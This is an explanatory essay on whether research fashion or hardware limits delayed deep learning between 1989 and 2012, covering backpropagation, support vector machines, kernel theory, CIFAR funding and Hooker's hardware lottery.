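# Did the neglect of neural networks in the 1990s and 2000s delay deep learning?

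## Neural networks, support vector machines and the years from 1989 to 2012

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks with many layers. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, and a training procedure uses data to set the strengths of the connections between them, called weights. Deep learning's breakthrough came with the convolutional network trained by backpropagation, which already worked in 1989, when a group at AT&T Bell Laboratories used one to read handwritten zip codes. Most machine learning researchers adopted such networks only after a 23-year lag, which ended in October 2012 when computer vision researchers saw the results of AlexNet, a convolutional network from the University of Toronto that had won that year's ImageNet image recognition competition by a wide margin.

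In those years many researchers came to prefer other methods, especially the support vector machine (SVM). Training an SVM is a convex problem, so every local minimum is a global minimum, and theory gives some assurance about how well the trained SVM will perform on new data. Some of the people who kept working on neural networks have since said that the field ignored them for no good reason. Another view is that computers were too slow, labelled images too scarce and training techniques too poorly understood for anyone to have done much better. Much of the dispute was about mathematics, so it helps to know how the two methods work.

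### A network for six pixels

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, trained a small network to detect whether a row of six pixels, each on (1) or off (0), reads the same from both ends. The network has six input units that hold the pixel values, two hidden units that take their inputs from the pixels, and one output unit that takes its inputs from the hidden units. Each hidden or output unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight on that connection, adds the products and a constant (the bias) to get a total x, and outputs y = 1/(1 + e^−x), which lies between 0 and 1.

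A network needs a hidden layer to detect symmetry. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, an image classifier, in the 1950s. It computed a single weighted sum of an image's pixels and corrected the weights after each mistake (Hardt and Recht, 2021, *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*). No weighted sum of pixels can detect symmetry, because a single pixel, taken alone, gives no evidence for or against it.

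After training, one hidden unit in the symmetry network had the weights 14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6 and −14.2 on the six pixels. The other had almost exactly the same weights with the signs reversed. In a symmetrical row, each pixel cancels its mirror image, so the totals are zero and the hidden units, which have a negative bias, stay off. The output unit, which has a positive bias, comes on. In any other row, the totals are not zero, so one of the hidden units comes on and suppresses the output. The sizes 3.6, 7.2 and 14.2 are roughly in the ratio 1:2:4, so different half-rows always produce different sums and only symmetrical rows cancel.

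Backpropagation produced those weights, starting from random numbers between −0.3 and 0.3 and adjusting them over 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible rows. To illustrate one step with invented numbers, suppose the row is symmetrical, so the output should be 1, but it is 0.6. The error is ½(0.6 − 1)² = 0.08, and its derivative with respect to the output is −0.4. Multiplying this by the slope of the squashing curve, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, gives −0.096, the rate at which the error changes with the output unit's total input. Suppose also that a hidden unit sends 0.5 along a connection of weight −3. The derivative for that weight is −0.096 × 0.5 = −0.048, so the weight should rise slightly. The derivative for the hidden unit's output is −0.096 × −3 = 0.288, so lowering that output would reduce the error. Multiplying 0.288 by the hidden unit's own slope, 0.25, gives 0.072, and the same rule then yields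 a correction for each weight between the pixels and the hidden unit. One backward pass covers every weight, however many layers there are, and each weight then changes slightly in the direction that lowers the error.

A network could instead be trained to find an edge, meaning a dark pixel next to a bright one, anywhere in the row. Five hidden units, each connected to all six pixels, would have 35 weights including biases, and each unit would have to learn to detect an edge separately. A convolutional network applies one small filter, with two weights and a bias, at each of the five positions along the row. This leaves only three numbers to learn, and a filter that has learned to detect an edge at one end of the row can also detect it at the other.

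In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989) did this in two dimensions. Their filters covered 5 by 5 pixels, and each filter in the first layer used the same 26 numbers at 576 positions. Further layers averaged neighbouring outputs, so that a slight shift or distortion of the digit mattered less, and then applied new filters. The network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 independent parameters. Training it on 7,291 handwritten and 2,549 printed digits took about three days on a Sun workstation. It misread 3.4% of the test set. They argued that a network in which every connection had its own weight would have had far too many parameters to generalise from that much data.

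### The support vector machine

An SVM sorts examples into two classes by placing a boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Suppose each six-pixel row is described by one number, m, the count of mirror pairs whose pixels differ. Symmetrical rows have m = 0, and all others have m ≥ 1. Any threshold between 0 and 1 separates them, and the SVM uses 0.5, the middle of the gap. The width of the gap is called the margin. The examples at its edges are called the support vectors, and they alone determine where the boundary goes.

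In general the boundary is the set of points where w·x + b = 0, with w a list of weights and b a constant. If one scales w so that the nearest examples score +1 and −1, the margin is 2/‖w‖, and a wide margin means a small w. Real data often allow no clean separation at all. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, dealt with this by letting examples violate the margin at a price. In the form that became standard, the SVM minimises

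½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ, subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

Here yᵢ is the label of example i, +1 or −1, the slack ξᵢ measures how far that example falls short of its side of the margin, and C sets how much each unit of slack adds to the total. (For their own experiments, Cortes and Vapnik squared the sum of the slacks.) In the symmetry example, w = −2 and b = 1. Suppose one row with m = 2 is mislabelled as symmetrical. No threshold on m then matches all 64 labels, but with C = 1 the best boundary stays at 0.5. The first term is ½ × 2² = 2, and the mislabelled row adds a slack of 4 because it scores −3 where it should score at least +1.

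The data contain only pixels, but m can be computed from them as (x₁ − x₆)² + (x₂ − x₅)² + (x₃ − x₄)², which is a weighted sum of squares and products of pixels. One could therefore list every pixel, square and product, 27 numbers in all, and look for a flat boundary in 27 dimensions. For digits of 256 pixels and products of up to seven of them, the list has about 10¹⁶ entries. Boser, Guyon and Vapnik (1992), in *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers*, showed how to find the widest margin in such a space without writing out the list. The calculation needs only dot products between pairs of examples. With suitable scaling, the dot product of two such lists equals a simple function of the original pixels, called the kernel. For squares and pairs, the kernel can be (u·v + 1)², where u and v are the pixels of the two examples. A kernel method is any method that works, as the SVM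 does, through a fixed similarity function between pairs of examples.

The network learned during training what its hidden units should compute from its input. With an SVM, the user fixes the features before training by choosing the kernel, and training only determines how to weight them.

In exchange, users of support vector machines got assurances that no one could give for a neural network. When the training data are separable, the expected error rate on new examples is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training examples. This bound does not depend on the number of dimensions. Cortes and Vapnik's degree-7 classifiers, trained on 7,300 postal digits, worked in a space of 10¹⁶ dimensions but had about 190 support vectors each, less than 3% of the number of training examples.

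SVMs also offered the assurance of convexity. Their objective is shaped like a bowl, so a procedure that keeps going downhill reaches the bottom from any starting point. Boser and colleagues counted this as an important advantage over algorithms whose solution depends on initial conditions. A bowl can have a flat bottom, with many equally good solutions, and *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition* (Burges, 1998) treats separately when a solution is global and when it is unique. Cortes and Vapnik state that the decision function is unique for their version, so two laboratories with the same data, kernel and C end up with the same classifier. Convexity does not help with choosing the kernel or C, which remained a matter of trial and judgement.

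The symmetry network shows why networks lack this property. Swapping its two hidden units changes the set of weights but not the network's behavior. The two units have opposite weights on the pixels, so halfway between the two settings all these weights are nearly zero, and a network with zero weights on its pixels detects nothing. The error therefore has two low points with a ridge between them, whereas a bowl has only one low point. Rumelhart and colleagues called the risk of ending in a local minimum the most obvious drawback of their procedure. They reported from experience, without a theorem, that it very rarely ended in a poor one, except in networks with barely enough connections for the task, and that adding a few connections opened a way around.

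### Dates

- 1986: Rumelhart and colleagues publish backpropagation in *Nature* and make it widely known. They were not the first to find it. Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), in *Neurons Spike Back*, a history of the field, list earlier versions by Linnainmaa (1970), Werbos (1974) and Yann LeCun (1985).
- 1987: About 600 scientists attend the first NIPS conference, now NeurIPS, in Denver. According to Fesenmaier, in *How Caltech Launched a Leading AI Conference*, it grew out of a workshop on John Hopfield's neural network model.
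- 1989: LeCun's group at Bell Laboratories presents the digit network.
- 1992: Boser, Guyon and Vapnik combine the wide margin with the kernel. Boser had been the second author of the 1989 digit paper, and the SVM came out of Bell Laboratories too.
- 1995: Cortes and Vapnik publish the version with slacks.
- Late 1990s: Interest shifts to SVMs and other kernel methods. Cardon and colleagues put the lean years for neural networks at 1995 to 2007, when institutional support was rare and conferences refused papers. Work went on all the same: LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, compared convolutional networks with other methods on a standard digit task.
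- 2006: Geoffrey Hinton introduces the term "deep learning", and a method of pretraining networks one layer at a time revives interest.
- 2011: DanNet, a convolutional network from Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland, wins four image recognition contests.
- 2012: AlexNet wins the ImageNet competition. A vision researcher whom Cardon and colleagues interviewed remembered its error rate as 17%, against 27% for the best of the others.

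Cardon and colleagues also counted citations in the Web of Science database, and found that neural network research overtook symbolic AI, the tradition of hand-written rules and logic, in the mid-1990s and stayed ahead. That is hard to reconcile with the phrase "lean years". But their two searches compared neural networks only with symbolic AI and did not look for SVMs. They also ran the searches in 2018, so the collection includes papers from the deep learning boom, whose citations may make neural networks look more prominent in the 1990s than they were. Still, the counts suggest that science as a whole never dropped neural networks. If there was neglect, it was mainly in machine learning and computer vision.

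### The latest of three dates

AlexNet combined graphics chips, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, and knowledge of how to train a large network. Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, an article for the Computer History Museum, writes that networks, data and chips each needed the others. If so, the date of success has a simple form. Let H be the first year in which affordable hardware could do enough computation, which researchers count in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. Let L be the first year in which enough labelled data existed, and T the first year in which some team had the necessary technique. Then success becomes possible in the year

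D = max(H, L, T).

Neglect delayed success only if it moved the latest of the three. Some invented dates show how much turns on this.

| Invented history | H | L | T | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First field, with neglect | 2009 | 2010 | 2006 | 2010 |
| First field, without neglect | 2009 | 2010 | 1998 | 2010 |
| Second field, with neglect | 2005 | 2008 | 2012 | 2012 |
| Second field, without neglect | 2005 | 2008 | 2004 | 2008 |

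Neglect holds back technique by eight years in both fields. This delays the second field by four years but doesn't delay the first, which would have had to wait until 2010 for labelled data anyway. A historian of the first field could document many real cases of unfair rejections and abandoned theses, but they would not be evidence of delay.

Neglect could have affected more than T. Few people will label a million photographs if nobody expects neural networks to make use of them, or write software to run those networks on graphics chips. Someone who blames fashion can therefore argue that it delayed any of the three dates, as long as it also delayed the last one.

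The formula is also a reason to doubt verdicts such as "60% hardware, 40% fashion". Suppose that hardware, data and technique all arrived in 2010, and that each could have arrived in 2000 with better luck or judgement. Success would still have come in 2010 if only one had arrived early, but in 2000 if all three had. Each factor therefore accounts for none of the ten-year delay if it is brought forward alone, and for all of it if the other two have already been brought forward, so the three shares add up to either zero or thirty years. Averaging over the different orders in which the factors could be brought forward gives each a third, but that is a bookkeeping convention and not evidence of what happened. We can still ask when success would have come if one named thing had gone differently, and that question has an answer.

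The three dates are less independent than the formula suggests. Rumelhart and colleagues added connections to get round bad minima, using more computation to make up for missing technique. Le Cun and colleagues used shared filters to build knowledge of images into the network, which reduced the data it needed. A team with better technique might therefore have managed with a slower machine, so H, L and T are best read as dates for a given method. They also depend on the task. For reading zip codes, D had arrived by 1989, with fewer than 10,000 training digits and one workstation. The lag concerns harder problems, above all recognizing everyday objects in photographs.

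### Working, acceptance and neglect

D is the year in which a method can work. The field may not accept that it works until later, and neglect can lengthen that interval even where it had no effect on D. DanNet is the obvious example. It won its contests in 2011, running on graphics chips, but Hsu notes that the data sets were smaller and that the results did not change computer vision. The share of leading vision papers that used neural networks rose from almost none before AlexNet to almost all afterwards. The year between the two networks' wins could be called a delay in acceptance. But DanNet had arguably not yet shown what vision researchers wanted to see, a win on a large and varied collection, so they had some reason to wait for more evidence.

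Something similar holds for technique. A researcher told Cardon and colleagues that during the lean years perhaps five laboratories in the world knew how to make neural networks work, and that his own could not train them. T, as defined above, is the date when the method worked for the first of those five. It did not yet work for everyone else, so outsiders who tried it, failed and went back to SVMs were being honest when they said it didn't work.

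Neglect should mean less research effort than a method's prospects justified, given what people could have known at the time. One possible cause is research fashion, where a method's current standing influences what researchers study, fund and accept more than the evidence for it warrants. A fall in interest is not enough to establish either. On the postal digits, Cortes and Vapnik reported 4.2% errors for their best SVM, which also trained faster, against 5.1% for LeCun's network. On a larger collection, with 60,000 training digits and no preprocessing, their SVM misclassified 1.1% of the test set, although its design made no use of the fact that neighbouring pixels belong together. A graduate student who read those results in 1995 and chose SVMs was following the evidence. If technique later proved to be the last thing missing, many sensible choices like that may have delayed deep learning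 by years. A referee who rejected a good network paper in 2000 out of prejudice wronged its authors, but may have delayed nothing if no one could have bought the hardware before 2007.

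## The case that research fashion caused the delay

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, and all three have said in some form that their field neglected it. Their papers and interviews contain an argument with four premises: that networks with many learned layers were a sound method, that researchers could have known this from the evidence they had, that very few people worked on such networks, and that more people would have found the missing techniques sooner. If all four hold, neglect delayed the discovery of those techniques. It also delayed deep learning, unless inadequate hardware or a lack of data would have held it up anyway.

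### Hinton on denial

Training data don't specify what a neural network's hidden units should detect. In *To Recognize Shapes, First Learn to Generate Images*, Hinton (2006) surveyed five strategies for dealing with this. One is to change the weights at random and keep whatever helps, which he considered hopelessly inefficient in a large network. Another is to use calculus, as backpropagation does. A network can also learn features that capture regularities in the images, leaving classification until later, or it can be trained to generate images, so that the hidden causes of each image are known. The remaining strategy is to fix the features in advance and learn only how to weight them, which Hinton described as denying the problem. Most work on perceptrons did this, and he called support vector machines "the current version of denial".

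Hinton's reason was that the kernel fixes an SVM's features in the same way. He granted that this worked "undeniably well" on many of the simpler benchmark tasks. He thought it inadequate for recognising three-dimensional objects, which a single layer of feature detectors cannot do efficiently. His accusation is therefore narrower than the word "denial" suggests. SVM users had read their results correctly but, if Hinton was right, they were wrong to judge the method's prospects by tasks too easy to expose its limits.

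Hinton also described two serious problems with backpropagation. If the random starting weights are small, the error signal shrinks at every layer on its way back. The hidden units described earlier have a slope of at most 0.25, so along a path where every weight is 1, the signal falls to less than a thousandth of its original size after five layers. If the starting weights are large, training may get stuck in a poor region.

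Labels also carry little information. Naming one of ten digits supplies at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Hinton's digit network took in 784 pixels and had hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 units, for a total of about 1.66 million weights. The labels on 50,000 training images therefore supply at most about a tenth of a bit per weight.

His remedy was pretraining, in which each layer first learned, without labels, to capture patterns in the layer below. Backpropagation then made only small corrections. On a version of the digit task that hides which pixels are neighbours, the error rate with pretraining was about 1.12%, compared with 1.6% for the best published result using backpropagation alone.

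All this counts against the premise that the method was already sound. According to Hinton, every general procedure for training many layers had serious computational weaknesses until shortly before he wrote. A sceptic in 2000 who said that nobody knew how to train deep networks was mostly right. The exception was the convolutional network, which had trained well since 1989. Bengio and LeCun (2007), in *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI*, could only guess why. The exception matters because AlexNet was a convolutional network.

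### Counting templates

Bengio and LeCun adopted Hinton's term "denial" for the belief that an SVM with a general-purpose kernel is all anyone needs, because it can approximate any function. They replied that the number of examples the SVM needs matters more, and that this number can be enormous with a local kernel.

The usual local kernel is the Gaussian, K(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖²/σ²). It equals 1 when two examples are identical and falls towards 0 as they grow apart, at a rate that depends on σ. An SVM with this kernel computes

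f(x) = b + Σ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

and classifies x by the sign of the result. Each term is a bump over one training example xᵢ, with height αᵢ. In effect, the SVM compares a new image with stored templates.

Bengio and LeCun start from a theorem by Michael Schmitt that a function with k bumps crosses zero at most 2k times along a straight line through the space of possible inputs. If the correct class changes 19 times along the line, the SVM needs at least 10 bumps, and each bump needs its own training example. They illustrate this with a boundary in the shape of a sine wave. A short formula describes the whole wave, but the SVM cannot use the formula and must learn the twists piece by piece. The number of examples needed therefore grows with the number of variations in the function, however regular they are. Bengio and LeCun add that if few examples lie near the wave, a straight boundary might be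 good enough, and two bumps can produce one.

Parity is a more extreme case. A row of pixels belongs to class +1 if an even number of them are on, and to class −1 otherwise. Changing any single pixel changes the class, so the rows most similar to a given row all belong to the other class, which is about the worst situation possible for a method that relies on similarity. Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux proved in *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines* that an SVM with Gaussian bumps of equal width needs at least 2^(d−1) of them to compute the parity of d pixels, which is half the number of possible rows. That is 32 bumps for six pixels and more than 500 million for thirty.

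For two pixels the bound is two bumps, which is easy to check by hand. Let g be the kernel's value for rows that differ in one pixel, so its value for rows that differ in both is g². A single bump over row 00 gives 1 at 00, g at 01 and 10, and g² at 11. The odd rows fall between the two even ones, so no choice of b separates the classes. Bumps over both 00 and 11 give 1 + g² at the even rows and 2g at the odd rows. The difference, (1 − g)², is always positive, so some b separates the classes. If g = 0.5, the totals are 1.25 and 1, and b = −1.125 works.

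The general proof is by contradiction. Bengio and colleagues first show that without b, every row needs a bump whose sign matches its class. Suppose that with b, fewer than half the rows had bumps. Then at least one even row and one odd row would have none. Every row has the same number of other rows at each distance, so equal bumps over all the rows can replace b. The two empty rows would then have bumps of the same sign, although their classes require opposite signs.

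The bound is correct, but it applies only to bumps centred on the data points. If training can move the bumps, d + 1 are enough, so six pixels need 7 instead of 32. A network with a single hidden layer can move them, so the theorem supports learned features but does not, by itself, support depth. The theorem also doesn't cover the polynomial kernels that Cortes and Vapnik used on digits, which are not local. Bengio and LeCun set these kernels aside because they tend to generalise poorly beyond the training data and because most users preferred linear or local kernels.

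The theorem also does not show that a deep network would learn parity from examples. A small network can compute it, but training still has to find the right weights. *The subset parity learning problem*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, argues that no new architecture can solve a related task in which the class depends on the parity of a secret subset of the bits.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that parity is also a toy problem, but replied that it can be extended to a smooth function with just as many variations, so the difficulty may carry over to realistic tasks. Bengio and LeCun's example about images is less rigorous but more relevant. Suppose two small shapes, each 5 by 5 pixels, can appear independently in any of 1,000 places on a blank image of a million pixels. A template matcher needs a template for every pair of places, a million in all, and comparing each with the whole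 image takes 10¹² operations. Detectors that look at only 25 pixels at a time need 50,000 operations. Convolutional networks exploit this saving. On cluttered photographs of toys, Bengio and LeCun's network made far fewer errors than their SVM.

This was a good argument, but Bengio's group didn't publish the first version of it until 2005, long after most of the field had chosen SVMs. Parts of it were older. In 1987 Johan Håstad had proved that some functions that a small circuit can compute with k + 1 layers need an exponentially large circuit if it has only k layers. An attentive researcher in 1995 might have suspected that shallow methods would run into trouble, but would have had to work out the case against kernels without help.

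### The CIFAR programme

In 2004, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a mostly publicly funded body, began supporting neural network researchers through a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. Hinton, Bengio and others had proposed the programme, and Hinton led it for ten years. According to Sandusky (2024), in *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*, its purpose was to find out how the brain learns and interprets what it sees, and to build machines "capable of learning in ways similar to humans".

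Mel Silverman, the physician who recommended programmes for CIFAR to fund, remembered meeting a group of about 15 people in a Vancouver hotel and hearing that they were "kind of weird". He persuaded CIFAR to give them about $10 million over ten years. In Deep Dojo's *Firsthand History of Deep Learning*, Bengio recalls having to press his students to work on neural networks because they feared that reviewers would reject their papers.

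Ten million dollars over ten years comes to about $67,000 per person per year, and some of it paid for work on other subjects. The first summer school, in 2005, had 28 participants. The schedule for CIFAR's *Neural Computation & Adaptive Perception Summer School* (2007) lists 21 short talks, including some on off-road robots, binocular rivalry and house prices. One speaker was Ilya Sutskever, who later co-authored AlexNet.

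Two years after the programme began, Hinton and two colleagues published the pretraining method that revived interest in deep networks. The programme's current web page, CIFAR's *Learning in Machines & Brains*, lists their paper first among its selected papers. The fashion view's best numerical argument is how small the programme was. If 15 people and a million dollars a year could revive a field, a funder could perhaps have revived it ten years earlier, provided that the ideas and the computers were ready.

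But CIFAR's money deserves only part of the credit. The pretraining method relied on a learning rule that Hinton had published in 2002, before the programme existed. CIFAR was one of several backers of neural networks, although admirers sometimes claim it was almost the only one. In their 2007 chapter, Bengio and LeCun thank the programme for making their discussions with Hinton possible, but they also acknowledge two grants from the US National Science Foundation and support from several Canadian bodies. CIFAR's support for Hinton predated the programme. He told Do (2025), in *Reach 2025*, that he moved to Canada in 1987 partly because CIFAR offered him a fellowship. The programme's $10 million came on top of existing salaries and grants, so the whole surviving effort cost more, although it was still small.

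### Researcher effort and thinking time

A more general version of the fashion view holds that progress throughout the history of deep learning has depended mainly on researchers' effort and thinking time, and much less on computing power. A commenter on LessWrong, writing after the release of GPT-4, defended this view with two thought experiments. If someone sent the recipe for a small GPT language model back to 2008, researchers could build a big enough computer from existing chips, or have new chips made, and get the model running within a year. If someone instead sent back modern computers without the recipe, the same researchers would need many years to reach GPT-3. The commenter argued that thinking of experiments, writing the code and making sense of the results takes far longer than waiting for training to finish.

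Another participant objected that AlexNet used convolutions, backpropagation and a type of hidden unit that others had already invented, and that only the scale was new. The commenter replied that working out how to scale a method up is an innovation, since methods from ten or fifteen years ago don't simply work when run on more chips. The central disagreement is whether this know-how is a technique that more researchers might have found earlier, or something they could learn only by running large networks, in which case they had to wait for the hardware.

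The thought experiments are guesses, and they concern language models after 2008, not image recognition in the 1990s. The emphasis on serial thinking time also makes it harder to blame neglect. Thinking is serial when each step has to wait for the one before. Suppose deep learning needed six insights in a fixed order, each taking a year of thought. That would take six years whether five laboratories or fifty worked on it. Neglect would cause delay only if work stopped between steps. If each insight lay unused for two years before anyone took it up, the six years would become eighteen. Blaming fashion therefore requires evidence of such gaps, as well as evidence that the field was small. The anecdote about Bengio's reluctant students suggests how a gap might arise, but not how long it lasted.

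### The witnesses are the winners

Most of the testimony comes from people who backed neural networks and later succeeded. After winning the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, Hinton told Do that everybody had said neural networks were the wrong approach, and "we were right". He advised researchers to look for something they think others are doing wrong, and not to give up until they understand why their own view is mistaken.

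To say that the field neglected neural networks, one has to know how often ideas that looked equally promising in 1998 later succeeded, and the pioneers' memories aren't enough to establish that. Suppose a hundred small groups each spend twenty years on an unpopular idea, and five turn out to be right. Those five win prizes and give interviews about how their persistence was rewarded. The other ninety-five may have been just as persistent and just as sure that the field was wrong, but no one interviews them. From the interviews alone, a reader could not tell whether five groups had succeeded or fifty.

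The people retelling the story also have reasons to like it. CIFAR, which published both Do's and Sandusky's articles, seeks donations for long-term research. BloombergQuint's *Apple and Its Rivals Bet Their Futures on These Men's Dreams* credits CIFAR with funding neural networks when they were "anything but fashionable". In *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*, a set of slides about an institute he co-founded, Hinton called the history a "sixty year battle for the soul of AI" and proposed paying for more professors and graduate students.

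Statements from before 2012 are more useful because the people who made them did not know how things would turn out. In a 1992 magazine article that Sandusky quotes, Hinton predicted that research on learning in artificial networks would "sooner or later" converge on the methods that evolution discovered, and that many new applications would follow. The applications did follow, and the article shows that he was confident before they did. But he set no date, so the prediction could hardly fail, and it gave a funder in 1992 little reason to act that year rather than ten years later.

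Bengio and LeCun's 2007 chapter is milder than the later interviews. It describes training deep networks as "somewhat neglected" and reports that, until very recently, such networks had often done worse than networks with one or two hidden layers. The chapter appeared in a book on kernel machines, which is some evidence that kernel researchers had not refused to listen. That evidence is weaker because one of the book's editors, Léon Bottou, had been LeCun's co-author in 1998.

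LeCun, one of the three main witnesses for the fashion view, has also offered other explanations. In IEEE Spectrum's *Facebook AI Director Yann LeCun on His Quest to Unleash Deep Learning*, he says that AI went through several winters because people claimed things they couldn't deliver. He was speaking of AI in general, but if the same was true of neural networks, some of the field's distrust was a reasonable response to broken promises. In Deep Dojo's collection, he stresses the importance of plentiful data and very large networks running on very fast computers, which is close to the fashion view's chief rival, the view that the hardware wasn't ready.

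## The case that hardware caused the delay

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then at Google Brain, argued that a research idea often succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. She called this winning the hardware lottery. Her main example of a good idea that was long unsuccessful was neural networks. Most of the algorithms existed by 1989, and she blamed the long wait before they succeeded largely on unsuitable hardware.

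### Processors, memory and graphics chips

An ordinary computer uses a central processing unit (CPU), which can carry out almost any sequence of instructions but has to fetch its data from memory through a narrow channel. When fetching the data takes longer than the arithmetic, the processor is idle much of the time. Computer scientists call this the von Neumann bottleneck.

Hooker says the bottleneck made CPUs very bad at matrix multiplication, which is most of the work in a neural network. A layer's weights form a matrix, a table with one row for each unit, and multiplying the matrix by the list of inputs gives every unit's total. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units has a million weights. For a single image, each weight is used in only one multiplication, so the processor has to fetch a new weight every time it multiplies.

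Graphics processing units (GPUs) suit this work better. Designers built them to draw video games, which requires doing the same simple calculation for many pixels at once. The units in a layer don't need each other's results, so a GPU can compute their totals at once too. Hooker calls it a fluke that a chip made for games turned out, in the 2000s, to be good at training neural networks.

Some researchers were already calling for massively parallel machines in the early 1980s, in essays that Hooker cites from a volume edited by Hinton and a colleague. She gives mostly economic reasons why they didn't get them. Suppose CPUs double in speed every two years, and a company spends three years designing a neural network chip that is eight times as fast as the CPUs on sale when it starts. By the time the chip is ready, it is less than three times as fast as the latest CPUs, and three years after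 that, CPUs have caught up.

The specialised machines that people did build fared badly. According to Hooker, most of those from the 1980s, such as the Connection Machine and Japan's fifth-generation computers, favoured logic programming and were poorly suited to neural networks. Thinking Machines, which made the Connection Machine, went bankrupt after its initial military funding ran out. In the 1990s engineers also made chips specifically for neural networks, but each new version needed custom silicon, and there was no consumer market to pay for it.

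The low standing of neural networks could have held back neural network chips, but not GPUs. People bought GPUs to play games, so GPUs would have arrived when they did whatever machine learning researchers thought of neural networks. The market for neural network chips depended on how many people wanted to run neural networks. If neural networks had been better regarded in the 1990s, one of those chips might have found enough buyers to survive. It would have needed a lot of them. Hooker puts the cost of a next-generation chip at $30 million to $80 million. That figure is recent, but it is several times the roughly $10 million that CIFAR's whole neural network programme had for ten years.

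Hooker also writes that on CPUs it "simply wasn't possible" to train deep networks with multiple layers. Taken literally, this is false, since LeCun's group trained a digit network with several layers on a workstation in 1989. Hooker herself mentions a Google team that used 16,000 CPU cores in 2012 to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, she says, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. The CPUs were an extravagant way to do it, but they worked. (They were also the CPUs of 2012, in the hands of a very rich company, so the example doesn't show that a university could have done the same in 2000.)

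The memory bottleneck was also mildest for the kind of network that eventually succeeded. LeCun's network reused its filters across the image, so each first-layer filter did 14,400 multiplications with only 25 weights, few enough to keep close to the processor. Even in an ordinary layer, a programmer could process 100 images together, so that each weight fetched from memory was used in 100 multiplications. The more basic problem was that CPUs were slow. A defensible version of Hooker's claim is that training a large network on CPUs cost too much for an academic budget, but then it matters who set those budgets and why.

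### Languages and libraries

Hooker makes a similar argument about software. Until the mid-1990s, AI departments mostly expected their students to master Lisp or Prolog, languages suited to rules and logic. Neural networks were cumbersome to write in either, and most people who built them used lower-level languages such as C++. She dates the first convenient alternative, Matlab, to 1992, and two libraries for neural networks, Lush and Torch, to 2002.

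Peter Norvig, who later co-wrote a standard AI textbook, ran into the problem as a graduate student at Berkeley. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by Gwern Branwen, quotes his account. Hinton gave a talk there, in about 1981 as Norvig remembered it, and the students were so excited about neural networks that they went back to the lab to build one. They wrote all the code themselves because there was none to download. Their network learned to compute the parity of two inputs, and then something a little more complicated. When they gave it a real problem, it ran overnight without converging. They let it run for one more day, then gave up and went back to knowledge-based systems.

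Gwern estimates that the whole attempt used the equivalent of less than a millisecond on a 2020 GPU. Norvig thinks a modern computer would probably have solved the problem in five seconds. He may be right, but the students may also have had a bug or a poor learning rule, which more speed would not have fixed. They had no good way to find out. They could have ruled out a bug with a tested library and tried ten other settings in a morning with a faster computer.

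LeCun's group had better tools. In 1988 he and Léon Bottou wrote a simulator for backpropagation, which they used for the 1989 digit networks. Its users wrote in Lisp, in a style somewhat like that of a modern library. The simulator later became Lush. At least one laboratory therefore had an early form of the missing software fourteen years before the date Hooker gives. Writing such a tool required programmers' time but no special hardware, and a small field has few programmers. Neglect could therefore have caused the lack of software more easily than the other parts of Hooker's explanation.

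### The hardware lottery since 2025

Hooker meant her history as a warning that chips designed for today's neural networks would make it more expensive to try anything else. Her example was the capsule network, which was designed to fix some weaknesses of convolutional networks. Capsule networks ran reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and Google's AI chips.

Others have since applied the argument to newer hardware. In *Beyond Moore's Law*, Yazdanbakhsh (2025) worries that chips built for Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, will leave alternatives such as text diffusion without efficient hardware, even if those would be better in the long run. He recommends more flexible chips and much shorter design cycles, since a chip takes two or three years to develop while algorithms can change within weeks. In *All in on MatMul?*, Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg (2025)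 extend the worry to matrix multiplication and warn of an "innovation monoculture". *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (2025) cites the hardware lottery as a reason to deliberately design algorithms and chips together, down to the physics of the circuits, since each already shapes the other.

Hooker's point about the cost of new chips may be weakening as chip design gets faster. Roach (2026) reports in *This is how AI should be used* that OpenAI, with help from AI, developed its Jalapeño chip in half the usual time. Faster design makes it cheaper to try an unusual idea, but OpenAI used the speed to fit a chip more closely to the kind of model it already runs. Richard Ho, its head of hardware, told Roach that the company wanted engineers who could see inside its models and decide what belonged in the hardware (*OpenAI Jalapeño design interview transcript*, Roach, 2026).

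None of this shows that a better idea is losing. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) likewise cautions that although Transformers owe part of their dominance to GPUs, that doesn't prove any alternative was superior. Someone who wanted to defend text diffusion today would have to guess how well it would perform on chips that don't exist, and a supporter of neural networks in 1995 had much the same difficulty.

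### LeCun's network on a laptop

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, then director of AI at Tesla, repeated one of LeCun's experiments to see what had changed. The experiment used a network with 9,760 weights, closely related to the digit network described earlier and from the same group and year. The original data seem to be lost, so he took digit images from a larger collection and shrank them to the size of the originals. He also had to guess some details that the 1989 paper left out.

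Training consisted of 23 passes through 7,291 digits. It took three days on the Sun workstation and about 90 seconds on the CPU of Karpathy's laptop, which was roughly 3,000 times as fast. If the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, as it usually does, the whole run needed some 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs, and the Sun performed about 250,000 of them per second. Karpathy also tried a powerful GPU, but it was slower than the laptop, probably because such a small network, trained on one digit at a time, gave it too little work to do in parallel.

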